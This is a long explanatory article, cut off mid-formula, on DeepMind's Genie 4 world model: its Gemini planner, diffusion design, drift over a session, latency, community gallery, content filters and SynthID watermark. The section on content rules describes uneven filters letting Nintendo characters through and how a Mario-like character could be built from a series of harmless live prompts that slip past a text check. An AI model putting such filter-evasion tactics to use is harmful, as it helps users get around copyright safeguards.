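A user's video on X shows how live prompts work in practice. 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the recording. The scene is a Victorian tea table with steaming coffee, cakes and a mouse in a suit that behaves like a person. The user typed three commands, translated here from the article's Chinese:

1. "A porcupine walks by."
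2. "The mouse grows wings."
3. "It flies up."

The mouse grew wings, took off and finally landed on the coffee cup. Behind the cup, a whole row of porcupines walked slowly past.

The Chinese version of the command specified one porcupine. If the original was also singular, Genie 4 got the animal and the action right but the number wrong. DeepMind insisted on exactly two axolotls, so extra animals may be a familiar problem.

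Giving the mouse wings is harder than adding an animal, because the model has to change the mouse while keeping it recognizable as the same one. A game engine could store the wings as a property of the character, but Genie 4 generates each frame from the ones before it. Once the wings appear, their presence in earlier frames leads the model to keep drawing them.

"It flies up" is the shortest command, but the system has to identify "it" as the mouse and not a porcupine. It also has to generate an ending, since the user didn't mention landing. The coffee cup was a sensible place to land because it was already in the scene.

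凤凰网 added that the user could steer the mouse with the keyboard and switch between first and third person while the scene stayed coherent. This is one clip that somebody chose to post, so it is good evidence that Genie 4 can handle such a sequence, but not that it usually does.

### What the Gemini models contribute

Genie 4 generates the picture and sound with help from two other Google models. Gemini Omni is from the company's family of video-generating models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is a fast general-purpose model.

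According to DeepMind, Gemini Omni "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior". In the tea scene, that would include how steam rises from coffee and how a suit creases when its wearer moves.

"Anchors" could mean that DeepMind started with a trained Omni model and taught it to respond to key presses, used Omni's videos as training material, or ran Omni alongside Genie 4 during the session. DeepMind's wording doesn't settle which, but the first is the most natural reading of its statement that Genie 4 "incorporates and builds on" Gemini capabilities. It would also make engineering sense, since a model that already generates realistic video has less left to learn.

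The role of Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearer. According to Gangwar, it breaks the main goal of a complex prompt into smaller steps, then continuously monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it to keep those steps on track. If the user asks for something unplanned, Gemini changes the remaining steps.

DeepMind's sample worlds for complex events suggest how it expects people to use this feature. In one, a magician stands beside an open wooden box with a peacock inside. In another, the user holds a wizard's wand in a room full of fragile porcelain animals that stay still. Both opening prompts leave out the obvious next event. The user presumably supplies it live, and Gemini works out what should follow.

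### A stove fire, step by step

凤凰网 used a kitchen fire to explain why Genie 4 needs a planner. If a stove catches fire, smoke should appear, the sprinklers should start and the people should react. The article doesn't credit this example to Google. Combined with Gangwar's account of the planning, it might go like this:

1. A user is exploring a restaurant kitchen as a waiter and types "The stove catches fire."
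2. Gemini breaks this into steps: flames rise from a pan, smoke gathers under the ceiling, the sprinklers start, and the cooks back away and leave.
3. Genie 4 receives the first step as text and generates flames. The user can keep walking around.
4. Gemini checks the new frames. When smoke has reached the ceiling, it sends the sprinkler step. If there is still no smoke, it can send that step again in different words.
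5. Before the sprinklers start, the user types "A cook puts a lid on the pan."
6. The old plan no longer fits. Gemini drops the sprinklers and the evacuation, and has the flames die, the smoke thin out and the cooks return to work.

Without the planner, Genie 4 would have only the user's sentence, the key presses and the frames so far. It could probably still generate the flames and smoke, which appear together in many videos. The sprinklers would be harder because their cause happened several seconds earlier and may no longer be in view.

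If a cook is chopping onions in one frame, it is plausible that the cook is still chopping in the next. Genie 4 could therefore generate two minutes of calm chopping beside a burning stove. Gemini can avoid this because its plan covers the whole event.

A patient user could do the planning by typing "Smoke fills the room", then "The sprinklers turn on", and so on. The planner saves the user time and can also respond to changes the user hasn't noticed.

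### Where the planning loop can fail

*拉爆游戏引擎？*, a Chinese technology article from 雷峰网, examined how this loop between Gemini and Genie 4 could break down. Its technical arguments are based on what DeepMind had announced, not on test results.

Gemini has to judge progress from what Genie 4 shows, which can be inconclusive. One of DeepMind's sample prompts has a robot arm release liquid from a pipette into a lab plate. 雷峰网 pointed out that a pipette above the right well doesn't prove any liquid went in. In the kitchen, a lid on the pan doesn't prove the fire underneath is out. A careful planner would mark the step as unconfirmed and wait for more evidence, but DeepMind hasn't disclosed whether Gemini does this.

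Timing is another weakness. In 雷峰网's example, a motorcycle is approaching a red light and Gemini sends an instruction to slow down. Genie 4 keeps generating frames while Gemini works, so the motorcycle may already be in the junction when the instruction arrives. If Gemini took one second, Genie 4 would generate 24 frames in that time. 雷峰网 suggested attaching a time and a condition to each instruction, so that the system can discard it if it no longer fits the scene.

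One problem is what 雷峰网 called a self-confirming loop. Suppose Gemini's next step is "The sprinklers put out the fire." Genie 4 generates a dying fire because the text describes one, and Gemini then treats the dying fire as evidence that the sprinklers worked. This is fine in a game, where the planner is supposed to decide what happens, but an engineer couldn't use it to find out whether those sprinklers could put out that fire.

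Genie 4 can generate many ordinary events correctly without a physics engine, and an AI agent could learn something from those. It is hard to know which events are correct, but independent checks would help. 雷峰网 went too far in arguing that an agent can't learn real physical limits from such a world without both independent checks and a separate physics engine.

One check that 雷峰网 proposed is to keep the starting scene the same and change only one action. A user can try a simple version by dropping a towel on a burner that is lit in one session and off in another. If the towel burns both times, Genie 4 is probably generating what usually happens in dramatic kitchen scenes and ignoring whether the burner is on. Results may vary even when the user changes nothing, so it takes several attempts to tell.

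### Why researchers call it a hybrid

凤凰网 reported that DeepMind's team described the arrangement as a "hybrid world model", in which a language model works with a diffusion model. Gemini, the language model, writes a plan in text, such as "smoke, then sprinklers", and Genie 4, the diffusion model, turns the plan into video.

A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise. To train one, engineers take a real picture and mix in random static:

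*x* = α*z* + σε

Here *z* is the clean picture in compressed form, ε is the static that the engineers added, and α and σ set how much of each goes into the mixture *x*. The picture looks slightly grainy when σ is small, and only static is visible when σ is large and α is close to zero. The network receives *x* and has to estimate ε.

After enough training, the network can turn pure static into a picture. It estimates the noise, removes some of it and repeats until the picture is clean. Any text or earlier frames it receives influence every estimate, so the picture fits them.

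For an interactive world, the model has to do this for each new moment. 雷峰网 explained that generation depends on the visual history, the user's actions and whatever text is currently in force. With sound included, the model's task is to generate a likely sample from:

*p*(*z*ₜ₊₁, *s*ₜ₊₁ | *z*₁ … *z*ₜ, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

The first Genie predicted frames from earlier frames and actions. This adds sound, *s*, and the current text, *c*, which can come from the user or from Gemini. A live prompt changes *c* but not the history. 雷峰网 noted that the model can't regenerate the whole history for every new instruction, so it has to continue from what has already happened. This is why the mouse at the tea table grew wings partway through, whereas a newly generated video could have shown it with wings from the start.

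Diffusion is hard to run in real time because removing noise takes several passes through the network. At 42 milliseconds per frame, twenty passes would leave about 2 milliseconds for each, while four would leave about 10. Hang Qi, a research engineer at DeepMind, said in an interview reported by 凤凰网 that the team had to adjust the model's configuration repeatedly to balance quality, speed and computing resources. The number of passes Genie 4 uses is not public.

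Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, used the term "hybrid" more broadly. In a briefing reported by TechCrunch and quoted on Slashdot, he predicted more systems with "Gemini writing code and text, and Genie ingesting that in real time". Code would be useful for exact rules, such as the door that opens after ten coins, because a few lines can keep a reliable count. But Kulkarni was talking about future systems, so his remark isn't evidence that Genie 4 already runs code for its worlds.

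### Native audio and dialogue

Qi explained that Genie 4 predicts picture and sound together in one model, rather than generating a silent video and passing it to a separate sound system.

This matters most for sudden events, such as a cook dropping a plate. A separate sound system would have to receive the frame and detect the impact before producing the crash, so the sound would tend to arrive late. A joint model can generate the impact and its sound together. 雷峰网 raised the possibility that sound and picture could fall out of sync if Genie 4 generated them at different rates. Qi's account makes this seem less likely, though the model may still mistime some sounds.

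Gangwar reported that Genie 4 adds ambient sound automatically, so users don't have to describe it. Of the 18 sample prompts on DeepMind's product page, 13 contain no description of sound. The other five show how users can specify it. The prompt for the saxophonist on the lake excludes background music except from instruments in the scene, and the one for the porcelain room specifies the dry sound of fingers shifting on a wooden wand.

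The sound ranges from background noise to dialogue, according to the announcement that らぼまる quoted, and can include music, according to TechCrunch's report.

Characters can talk to each other, react to events or speak directly to the user. Their dialogue has to make sense as well as match the picture. For example, if a user in DeepMind's Japanese station asks the railway inspector when the red train leaves, the inspector's voice has to match his lips, and he needs a sensible answer, which should stay the same if the user asks again.

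Qi said that Gemini helps when the system has to understand a situation and respond to it, but didn't explain how the two models divide the work of a conversation. Gemini may write the inspector's answer as text, which Genie 4 then turns into a voice and moving lips. If so, consistent answers should be easier than consistent scenery, because a short conversation fits entirely in a language model's context.

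The inspector can speak aloud, but the user probably has to type the question, since the developer version doesn't accept live audio.

DeepMind says the accuracy of real-time audio still needs work. According to 凤凰网, Diego Rivas of Google DeepMind also acknowledged that the team hasn't fully worked out how to make sound and text accurate. What characters say is therefore not reliable, which matters especially in an educational world. For example, a museum guide in a generated Rome may speak fluently but name the wrong emperor.

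### The Gemini companion

During a session, an optional Gemini companion comments on the scene, suggests where to go or what to try, and can trigger events itself.

The companion is likely to be most useful to people who enter a world and can't think of anything to do. In the tea scene, for example, it might suggest looking behind the coffee cup. The companion differs from the Project Genie agent, which helps design a world before exploration begins, and from the planner, which works on events in the background.

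It is better to leave the companion off when testing a world. Otherwise, if a porcupine turns blue, the user may not know whether the model drifted or the companion asked for the change. Each event the companion triggers is also another change for Genie 4 to keep consistent.

### What Google has and hasn't disclosed

Google has explained what each part of the system does, but much less about how the parts work inside.

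| Part | What Google has disclosed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 | It generates picture and sound together in real time | Model size, training data and full architecture |
| Gemini Omni | It anchors appearance and behavior | Whether it runs during a session or only contributed to Genie 4's development |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | It plans steps, observes the scene and revises the plan | How often it checks, how long it takes and how it decides that a step is complete |
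| Text captions | Genie 4 received steps as captions during a robotics experiment with Gemini 4 Argon, a different Gemini model | How captions enter the network, and whether Gemini 3.8 Flash sends its steps in the same way |
| Dialogue | Gemini helps with understanding and replies | Which model chooses the words |

DeepMind disclosed more about the first Genie. Bruce and colleagues reported that it had 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and described its training videos and main components. Without comparable details for Genie 4, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from a better world model and how much from Gemini's planning. Running the same prompts with and without the planner would help separate the two.

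雷峰网 described two ways Genie 4 could keep track of a changing scene. The information could be implicit in the compressed frames, or the system could keep an explicit list of objects, positions and completed events. 雷峰网 concluded that DeepMind hadn't disclosed enough to tell which is right.

The implicit version seems more likely. DeepMind warns that objects can shift or drift over time, and an explicit list should reduce this. DeepMind also said that Genie 3 stayed consistent without an explicit 3D model. But neither point rules out a partial list, and Gemini's plan may already serve as a rough record of events.

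gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) is less reliable on the architecture. It attributed Genie 4's abilities to "modern diffusion or transformer-based video synthesis", as if these were alternatives. Diffusion is a method of generating something from noise, while a transformer is a type of neural network, and one model can use both. DeepMind's Genie 2 did, since it was a diffusion model with a large transformer at its core. Genie 4 may well have the same combination, but DeepMind hasn't confirmed it.

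gen-ai.news was on firmer ground when it described a fast generator paired with a slower reasoning model. This fits DeepMind's account, as long as "slower" means slow compared with a frame every 42 milliseconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash is quick for a language model.

凤凰网 described Genie 4 as the start of a move from predicting pictures to simulation with planning. This is true of the system as a whole, but Gemini provides the explicit plan, while Genie 4 still predicts what the user will see and hear next.

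## How long a world stays consistent and where it fails

Published figures for how long a Genie 4 world lasts range from 45 seconds to two minutes, mostly because they measure different things. A session limit is when Google's servers stop generating video, whatever state the world is in. Coherence is how long the world still looks and behaves like the one the user entered. Memory is how far back the model can use earlier video to redraw something that has been out of view.

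### The conflicting durations

The two-minute figure dates from the October announcement. 凤凰网, citing The Verge, reported that Genie 4 can keep a scene coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as the trial version of Genie 3. 爱范儿's *刚刚，谷歌 Genie 4 发布，120 秒的世界却让我看见 AI 的未来* (2026), a Chinese technology article, describes the limit more dramatically, saying that the world holds for 120 seconds and then everything starts to collapse.

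For developers, 120 seconds is also the session limit, so they can't see whether a world would fail after that. 凤凰网科技 reported in November that, according to Google's documentation, visual coherence and object permanence (things still existing, unchanged, when the user looks away and back) are best in the first 45 to 90 seconds. Any decline developers see therefore starts before the limit and is probably gradual. The last 30 seconds of a full session cost a developer about $3 and are likely to be the least reliable.

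Google DeepMind's product page gives a shorter figure, "around a minute of continuous interaction". The figure may date from October, although Google has since edited the page to mention the release in Project Genie. Google may instead mean the length of session that usually works well, since a minute is close to the middle of the 45-to-90-second range. Or Project Genie may end Genie 4 sessions sooner than the API does. Subscribers can find out by timing their first session, and until then it makes sense to do anything important in the first minute.

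"Twice as long as Genie 3" refers to Project Genie's old 60-second limit, not the few minutes that DeepMind claimed for Genie 3 in 2025. The comparison was accurate for 22 days, until the three-minute limit that overfeed.news reported took effect. Genie 3 sessions can now run 50% longer than the developer maximum for Genie 4.

| Model | Duration | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | A few minutes | Continuous interaction, as DeepMind announced in August 2025 |
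| Genie 3 | About 1 minute | Visual memory, from the same announcement |
| Genie 3 | 60 seconds | Session limit in Project Genie until November 2026 |
| Genie 3 | 3 minutes | Session limit in Project Genie since 18 November |
| Genie 4 | Around 1 minute | Continuous interaction, according to DeepMind's product page |
| Genie 4 | 45 to 90 seconds | Period of best coherence, according to developer documentation |
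| Genie 4 | 120 seconds | Session limit for developers |

A longer session doesn't guarantee that a world will stay consistent for longer. TechSpot reported on a Google talk given at the Game Developers Conference before the November upgrade. It said Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for about a minute, after which the scene quickly turned into chaotic, hallucinated graphics. In the initial release, worlds stayed consistent for only a few seconds.

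That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 announcement, which CometAPI, a reseller of access to AI models, summarized as claiming that objects and layout persist "across minutes". The two accounts may describe different kinds of session. A user who walks steadily forward through a forest can see convincing trees for several minutes because they never return to the earlier ones, while a user who keeps returning to the same clearing will notice problems much sooner. The "few seconds" figure is harder to explain, because even Genie 2 usually managed 10 to 20 seconds. The November upgrade may also have improved Genie 3's consistency, though a longer timer would not have done so by itself.

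### Why worlds drift

With no stored 3D scene to consult, Genie 4 works from a rolling window of past frames, according to 凤凰网科技. In the harbor world from earlier, with its three blue boats, the window would work like this:

1. The session opens facing the quay. The first frames show the boats, and they enter the window.
2. The user turns toward the street. New frames show houses, and the boats remain only in the older frames.
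3. Once the window is full, every new frame pushes out the oldest one.
4. The user turns back. If frames with the boats are still in the window, the model can use them to redraw the same boats. If not, it has to rely on the written description and whatever else it can still see.

In the last case, the model may well produce three blue boats again, because the prompt specifies their number and color. But the prompt doesn't specify their masts, cabins or order, so the model has to generate those details anew.

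With a window of *W* frames, the model generates the next frame from:

*p*(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *z*ₜ₋*W*₊₁ … *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋*W*₊₁ … *a*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

As before, *z* is a compressed frame, *a* an action and *c* the current text, with sound left out for simplicity. The subscripts now start at *t* − *W* + 1 instead of 1, so anything older doesn't directly affect the picture. Google hasn't published *W* for Genie 4. If Genie 4 had Genie 3's one-minute memory, *W* would be 1,440 frames, and the opening view would start to drop out of memory halfway through a two-minute session. That would fit the documentation's advice about the first 45 to 90 seconds, though the decline could have other causes.

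Details can also drift while they are in view. If the corner of a square tower comes out slightly rounded in one frame, the model generates the next frame partly from that rounded corner. It has no stored tower to compare the frame with, so the error can persist or grow.

Even a tiny error rate matters at 24 frames a second. If each frame had a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently changing a particular detail, the chance that it had changed would be 13 percent after one minute, 25 percent after two and 35 percent after three. These numbers are only an illustration. A real model can sometimes use older frames to correct an error, and the risk depends on what the user does.

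Google DeepMind says that complex edits, longer sessions and movement around the scene make drift more noticeable. After an edit, the new text conflicts with the frames in the window, which still show the old scene. Moving around fills the window with new places and pushes out the old ones, so a user who stands still should get the most stable world.

### What a game engine remembers about a door

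A game engine stores whether a door is locked, so the door stays locked while the player is away. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) uses this example to explain why Genie 4 can't yet replace an engine. When the door comes back into view, Genie 4 has to work out again whether it is locked, and a locked door often looks exactly like an unlocked one.

A larger window would help with the door's appearance, but 雷峰网 pointed out that a longer history takes more computation and that a few important facts can get lost among thousands of frames of irrelevant movement. It suggested splitting the memory. Recent frames would preserve short-term details such as a character's posture, while a compact record would store what each object is, what happened to it, when, and with what result. The system could gradually compress the old frames and look up the record when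 needed.

The record and the picture can then disagree. In 雷峰网's example, the record lists a door as closed, but the model draws it open. The record may be out of date because someone has opened the door, or the picture may have drifted. The system would have to compare times and sources to decide which is right, and a wrong choice would carry over into everything that follows.

The lack of a stored scene also helps explain why users can't resume a finished session. A conventional game can save a level as a short list of positions, possessions and completed tasks. The nearest equivalent in Genie 4 is its window of recent frames. Google could in principle save those frames and load them later, but they would restore only the most recent part of the session, and not, for example, a street that had already left the window.

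### Weaknesses that Google acknowledges

The best examples of failed object permanence come from Google's own demonstration videos. Popular AI collected three observations by viewers on Hacker News, a technology forum:

- In the dragon ride, a second castle appears as the camera moves. DeepMind's prompt asks for "a huge castle", in the singular.
- A castle tower changes from square to round between roughly 0:29 and 0:40.
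- In a scene with two people on a motorcycle in Hong Kong, a rider who started without a helmet later has one.

The prompt for the motorcycle scene gives the woman a helmet and the man none, and asks for their faces to be large and overlapping. If the man gained a helmet, the model may have transferred it from the passenger next to him. These are viewers' observations rather than a controlled test, but anyone can check them against the same seconds of video. They are also more informative than similar observations of random users' clips, since Google presumably chose its best material. Popular AI noted that DeepMind had shortened the sequences, so the parts it cut may also have contained errors.

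Scenes with several independent characters are harder because the model has to keep each one's identity consistent. In DeepMind's Japanese station, a passenger may walk behind the railway inspector and come out on the other side. Popular AI pointed out that replacing her with another plausible commuter isn't good enough. Few users would notice the substitution in a crowd, but they would if the passenger had just asked the inspector to hold her suitcase. The model would then have to keep track of both people, the suitcase and who had it.

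Board games raise the same difficulty. In DeepMind's robotics experiment, a simulated humanoid robot plays checkers. According to 雷峰网, each move requires the robot's arm and one piece to move while every other piece stays where it is, and the robot has to keep hold of the piece until it lets go. A user who sets up a game between two characters can easily check for errors by counting the pieces after each turn.

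A generated version of a real place can mislead people even if it stays consistent. According to 爱范儿, some photojournalists testing Genie 4 are turning historical photographs into explorable scenes. If a photograph of a 1920s market shows only one side of the square, Genie 4 generates the opposite side when the viewer turns around. That side looks equally authentic but has no historical evidence behind it. 爱范儿 cautioned that such scenes are not accurate reconstructions of history.

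Text is usually legible only if the opening description includes it. A live prompt such as "A sign on the door reads Closed" may not work as well, because DeepMind's warning refers specifically to the "input world description". Drift is also easier to notice in lettering than in something like a roof, because a slight change to one letter can turn a word into nonsense.

Audio can have errors that the picture doesn't show. Footsteps on snow may sound like gravel, or the station may keep humming after the train has left. A gull's cry or a character's voice might also change over two minutes, and the user has no preview to compare it with. DeepMind hasn't said which audio errors are common.

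### How quickly the world responds

On a fast connection, Genie 4 responds to a key press in about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and to a text edit in about 1 to 2 seconds, according to 凤凰网科技, which took the figures from Unite.AI's account of a Google developer guide. At 24 frames a second, that is a delay of about 5 to 12 frames for a key press and 24 to 48 for a text edit.

Controls can lag even when the picture is smooth, because video can arrive at a steady 24 frames a second with every frame half a second late. The delay includes the time taken to send the key press to Google, generate the response, compress the video and send it back.

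The delay matters more in fast-moving worlds. Half a second is acceptable when a cat is strolling along a quay, but DeepMind's dragon flies at 140 kilometers an hour, so it would cover between 8 and 19 meters before responding to a key, and up to 78 meters before a text edit took effect. Flying it through a narrow gate would be frustrating. In such worlds it is better to steer early and lightly, since a user who presses the key again during the delay will probably overshoot.

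Distance from Google's US data centers adds to the delay. 凤凰网科技 reported that control becomes noticeably jerky when the network round trip takes more than 150 milliseconds. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip between Sydney and Los Angeles, roughly 12,000 kilometers apart, takes at least 120 milliseconds. That leaves at most 30 milliseconds for detours and network equipment. London is about half as far from the US East Coast, so the minimum round trip is about 60 milliseconds.

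Developers can measure the round-trip delay before opening a paid session and warn distant visitors. A subscriber with a slow connection can use a wired network or choose a slower-paced world. Google hasn't said whether Project Genie relies on the same US data centers.

### A test with five details

A user can measure consistency by noting five details that have no reason to change on their own, looking away, then looking back and counting how many have changed. In the harbor, these might be the number of boats, the color of the nearest door, the number of windows above it, the shape of the chimney, and a coil of rope on the quay. Gulls and waves are unsuitable because they move anyway.

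This schedule fits into a two-minute session:

| Time | What to do | What a changed detail suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 seconds | Stand still and look at all five details | The starting point for comparison |
| 10–25 seconds | Turn away for five seconds, then turn back | Weak memory even for recent frames |
| 25–70 seconds | Walk around a corner, return and look again | Details lost through movement or a longer absence |
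| 70–85 seconds | Type "The fog lifts" and wait for it to happen | The edit changed more than the weather |
| 85–110 seconds | Turn away, turn back and look a last time | The edited world is less stable than the original |

If the session ends after a minute, the user can run the walk as a separate test. Comparing the details afterwards in a recording is easier than taking notes while steering.

A second session without any turning, walking or live prompts serves as a control. If the chimney changes shape there as well, neither the user's absence nor the edit caused the change. In third person, the cat is another control because it is always on screen. If its stripes change, the model is losing details even of things in view.

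One session proves little, because the same prompt can produce a consistent world one time and an inconsistent one the next. Checking five details in each of five sessions gives 25 observations. Even if none of those details changes, the true rate of change could be as high as about 12 percent by the rule of three, which divides three by the number of observations. The real uncertainty is larger because details in the same session tend to fail together. Five full sessions would cost a developer about $60, so most people will have to accept a rough estimate.

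Changes the user causes are a harder test. If the cat knocks over a bucket, the opening description doesn't record that, so the frames are the model's only record of it. CometAPI said DeepMind's demonstrations of Genie 3 preserved such changes, including paint on a wall and a moved chair. Popular AI proposed a more demanding test, in which an agent picks up an object, puts it down, does several other things and then returns to it. It also recommended counting failures over many runs, including those too poor to use in a trailer.

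### What early users tried

In the first public trials of Genie 4, people tested what it could create more than how consistent its worlds stayed. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access, asked for a neo-Gothic brutalist city with robots and horses. According to 爱范儿, the city was ready within a minute, and Mollick added a dragon and a friendly otter while exploring it. Justine Moore, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, posted a drive through a generated city and jokingly called it "GTA Waymo", after the *Grand Theft Auto* games and the robotaxi company.

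To test consistency, Mollick would have needed to note the buildings behind the dragon, fly away and come back. Driving a car is also a weak test, because the driver rarely sees the same street twice.

Tim Simmons of the video channel *Theoretically Media* came closer to testing consistency. Popular AI described his early-access video as an exploration of scale, consistency and the limits of interaction. The viewers who found the extra castle and the changing tower were also looking for consistency errors, but they had only Google's edited footage. None of this gives a failure rate for Genie 4, which a developer would need before building a puzzle that depends on a door staying locked.

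### Choosing between Genie 3 and Genie 4

Genie 4 is the better choice for most short scenes, particularly those with people. According to The Verge's report, as relayed by 凤凰网, Genie 4 has better physical effects and more consistent human characters than Genie 3. It also has sound, dialogue and Gemini's planning. A conversation with a station inspector, a magic trick and a storm that builds over a minute depend on these features.

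Genie 3 suits longer, quieter exploration. Three minutes is enough for a flight along a coast or a slow walk through a forest, where the user keeps moving forward and has little reason to look back. Genie 3 is also the only choice for starting from a panorama.

The choice is less obvious for a world where the user has to return to the same place, such as a small maze or a search for a hidden object. Genie 4 probably generates a more convincing maze, but Genie 3 offers longer sessions. Part of that longer session may exceed Genie 3's memory, however. Running the five-detail test once or twice in each model is more informative than comparing session limits, and subscribers aren't charged by the minute for it. The first minute is the fairest basis for comparison because both models should be at their best then.

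Developers can design some projects to avoid the problem. A mystery set in one room keeps most of the evidence in view. If the opening prompt includes a short list of fixed facts, such as "The door is red. There are two candles", the model can still use them after the early frames have left the window. Developers can also keep the score, the inventory and the state of every door in ordinary code, and send a text edit when one of them changes. The code will then record that a door is locked even if the picture is wrong.

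### Linking worlds together

World chaining in Genie 3 allows longer journeys. Three full sessions would add up to nine minutes, enough to leave a village, cross a forest and arrive at a castle. Each new world can have its own description, so the castle doesn't have to be generated from a forest that has drifted for three minutes.

Google hasn't explained in detail how much carries over from one world to the next. A simple method would be to start the castle world from the last frame of the forest. That would keep the character and the light similar, but one frame shows only what is in front of the camera, so the village and the bucket the cat knocked over there would be missing. A mistake in that frame, such as a second tail on the cat, could also become part of the new world.

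Chaining makes a journey longer but doesn't necessarily give the model a longer memory, so it works best for stories that move in one direction. If the user turns around at the castle and walks back to the village, Genie 3 may have to generate a new village. The new village can be expected to match the old one only in details that the user writes into the description or supplies as a picture.

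## Publishing and remixing worlds: the gallery, watermarks and content rules

When a session ends, the user can keep the prompt and a recording, but the world is gone. The community gallery, which Google added in November, lets users publish their worlds for others to view and build on.

Project Genie launched with a gallery of curated worlds, and by October it included user-created worlds, according to Google's help page. The November announcement, as quoted by らぼまる, introduced "a community gallery", so the main change is probably that users now decide what to publish.

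### What a published world contains

A gallery entry could be a recording, the prompt and settings that produced it, or both.

Google's help page doesn't specify what a gallery entry contains, but it most likely includes both the world's prompts and something people can view without generating a new world. In October, people without access to Project Genie could still view worlds in the gallery, so Google must have had such material to show them. Remixing builds on an existing world's prompts, as Rivas and colleagues explained in January, so the system must keep those too.

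A recording can look very different from a new run of the same world's opening prompt. If somebody publishes the harbor world from earlier, the recording might show a fisherman walking along the quay and untying a boat. A visitor who starts a new run from the opening prompt will probably get the cat and three blue boats but no fisherman, because the creator added him with a live prompt. Unless the gallery also saves live prompts, the visitor has to guess what the creator typed.

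If a world began with a reference photograph of a harbor, its text prompt alone will produce a different harbor. But if the gallery shares the photograph, everyone can see private details in it, such as a house number. The help page doesn't explain what happens to uploaded pictures when a user publishes a world.

The help page also has no instructions for publishing, since it predates the community gallery. These precautions make sense whatever the button looks like:

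1. Download the recording.
2. Save the opening prompt and any live prompts in a separate document.
3. Run the opening prompt again. If the second world is much worse, visitors may be disappointed too.
4. Check the picture, the text and the sound for anything private.

### Remixing with the agent

A user who borrows a world can ask the Project Genie agent to change its structure, soundtrack or rules. In the harbor world, they might ask it to put the boats on a canal between tall houses, replace the sound of the gulls with an accordion, or let the cat float for a moment whenever it jumps.

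Of these three changes, only the canal will show in the preview image, so it is easier to settle the structure first. The result is still a new world, and even the parts the user wanted to keep may look different.

Google launched the update with two collaborations, *Villa Giallo* and *The Life of Ants*. "Giallo" means yellow in Italian but is also a genre of Italian murder thrillers, so the villa may be the setting for a mystery. *The Life of Ants* sounds like a nature film seen from ground level.

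If so, they require different things of the model. In a mystery, visitors return to the same rooms and could mistake a door that has moved for a clue. An ant colony has hundreds of independent characters, which are difficult to simulate, but hardly anyone would notice if one ant turned into another.

### Safety checks and blocked prompts

Google DeepMind says that before the October preview, it ran "rigorous" internal safety evaluations of Genie 4 to prevent harmful or malicious content. It gave the model to the trusted testers only after these evaluations. Its product page doesn't include the evaluation results or the testers' findings, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the testing was.

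Project Genie users must also follow Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which covers its AI products generally. The help page forbids users from knowingly generating "harmful, illegal, or inappropriate content" and mentions precautions to protect minors and uploaded photos of people.

A generation can fail because the prompt broke a rule, because load is heavy, or because Google's imagery policy excludes the chosen Street View location. If a harmless prompt, such as a plain meadow, works and the original fails again, the original wording or picture is probably the problem. Google asks users to send feedback if the tool blocks them unexpectedly.

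In October, users could report an offensive result by opening the project, hovering over the clip, clicking "More" and then "Flag output", and selecting what was wrong. These steps apply to clips in a user's own projects. The main menu has a separate form for legal complaints, which is probably the safer choice for someone who finds their own face or artwork in another person's world.

### Mario, Zelda and the January prototype

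Journalists tested the limits on protected characters as soon as the first version of Project Genie came out. Kotaku reported that Jay Peters of The Verge, who had early access, made playable imitations of several Nintendo games. One resembled *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild* and had a working paraglider.

After the launch, users shared clips of Nintendo's Mario and Link and Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog on social media. ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reported that the tool apparently had no specific guardrails against copyrighted material. Phillips (2026) criticized a "telling lack of restrictions" in *Google AI Project Genie Allows You to Create Playable Worlds From Prompts*.

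Bellan found that the prototype blocked nudity, Disney material and other copyrighted content. The filters were uneven, though, and let Nintendo's characters through.

Phillips also thought that Google had trained the model on copyrighted games. DeepMind had trained the first Genie on gameplay videos, which makes this more plausible. The paraglider is also decent evidence, because a still picture of one doesn't show how it behaves in the air. But it isn't proof, since a model could learn something about gliding from other footage.

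Diego Rivas, DeepMind's product manager, told The Verge that the company was "monitoring closely and listening to user feedback", according to Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'*. Google then seems to have tightened its filters. Users who tried to make Mario-like worlds reportedly got a warning about the "interests of third-party content providers".

The January reports contain much less about real people. Creative Bloq reproduced a post by a user who had asked for a game "better than GTA VI, made by Leslie Benzies". Benzies is a real game producer, so the tool evidently didn't reject every famous name, but the user only credited him as the game's maker and didn't ask the model to show him.

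### The rules for Genie 4

Google hasn't announced a separate rule on characters or likenesses for Genie 4. DeepMind describes the model's guardrails as strict and consistent with its safety policies for other models. Neither the product page nor the help page lists blocked characters, so users have to try a character to find out whether it's blocked.

Genie 4's filters have more to check because users can now type prompts after entering a world. In January they couldn't, so Google could check the whole description beforehand. Now a user can start with a short man in a field, then add blue overalls, a red cap and a mustache one at a time. Each prompt is harmless by itself and none names Mario, so a filter can detect the resemblance only by checking the prompts together or analyzing the image.

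The January prototype was silent, but Genie 4 characters can speak, so a character could imitate a real person's voice without looking like them. The help page's precaution for uploaded photos doesn't cover voices.

The gallery also gives Google a more direct role in disputes. When users posted their clips on social media, a game company could ask the platform to remove them. If a clip is in Project Genie's gallery, Google has to decide whether it stays up.

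### How an imperceptible watermark works

All video and audio from Project Genie carries SynthID, Google's imperceptible watermark, according to overfeed.news. That includes worlds made with Genie 3. DeepMind promises to put the watermark in everything Genie 4 generates, so video from developers' apps should also carry it.

A simple watermark for pictures uses a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel. The generator makes each +1 pixel brighter by one level out of 256 and each −1 pixel darker by one level, which is too small a change to see. To check a picture, a detector calculates:

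*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

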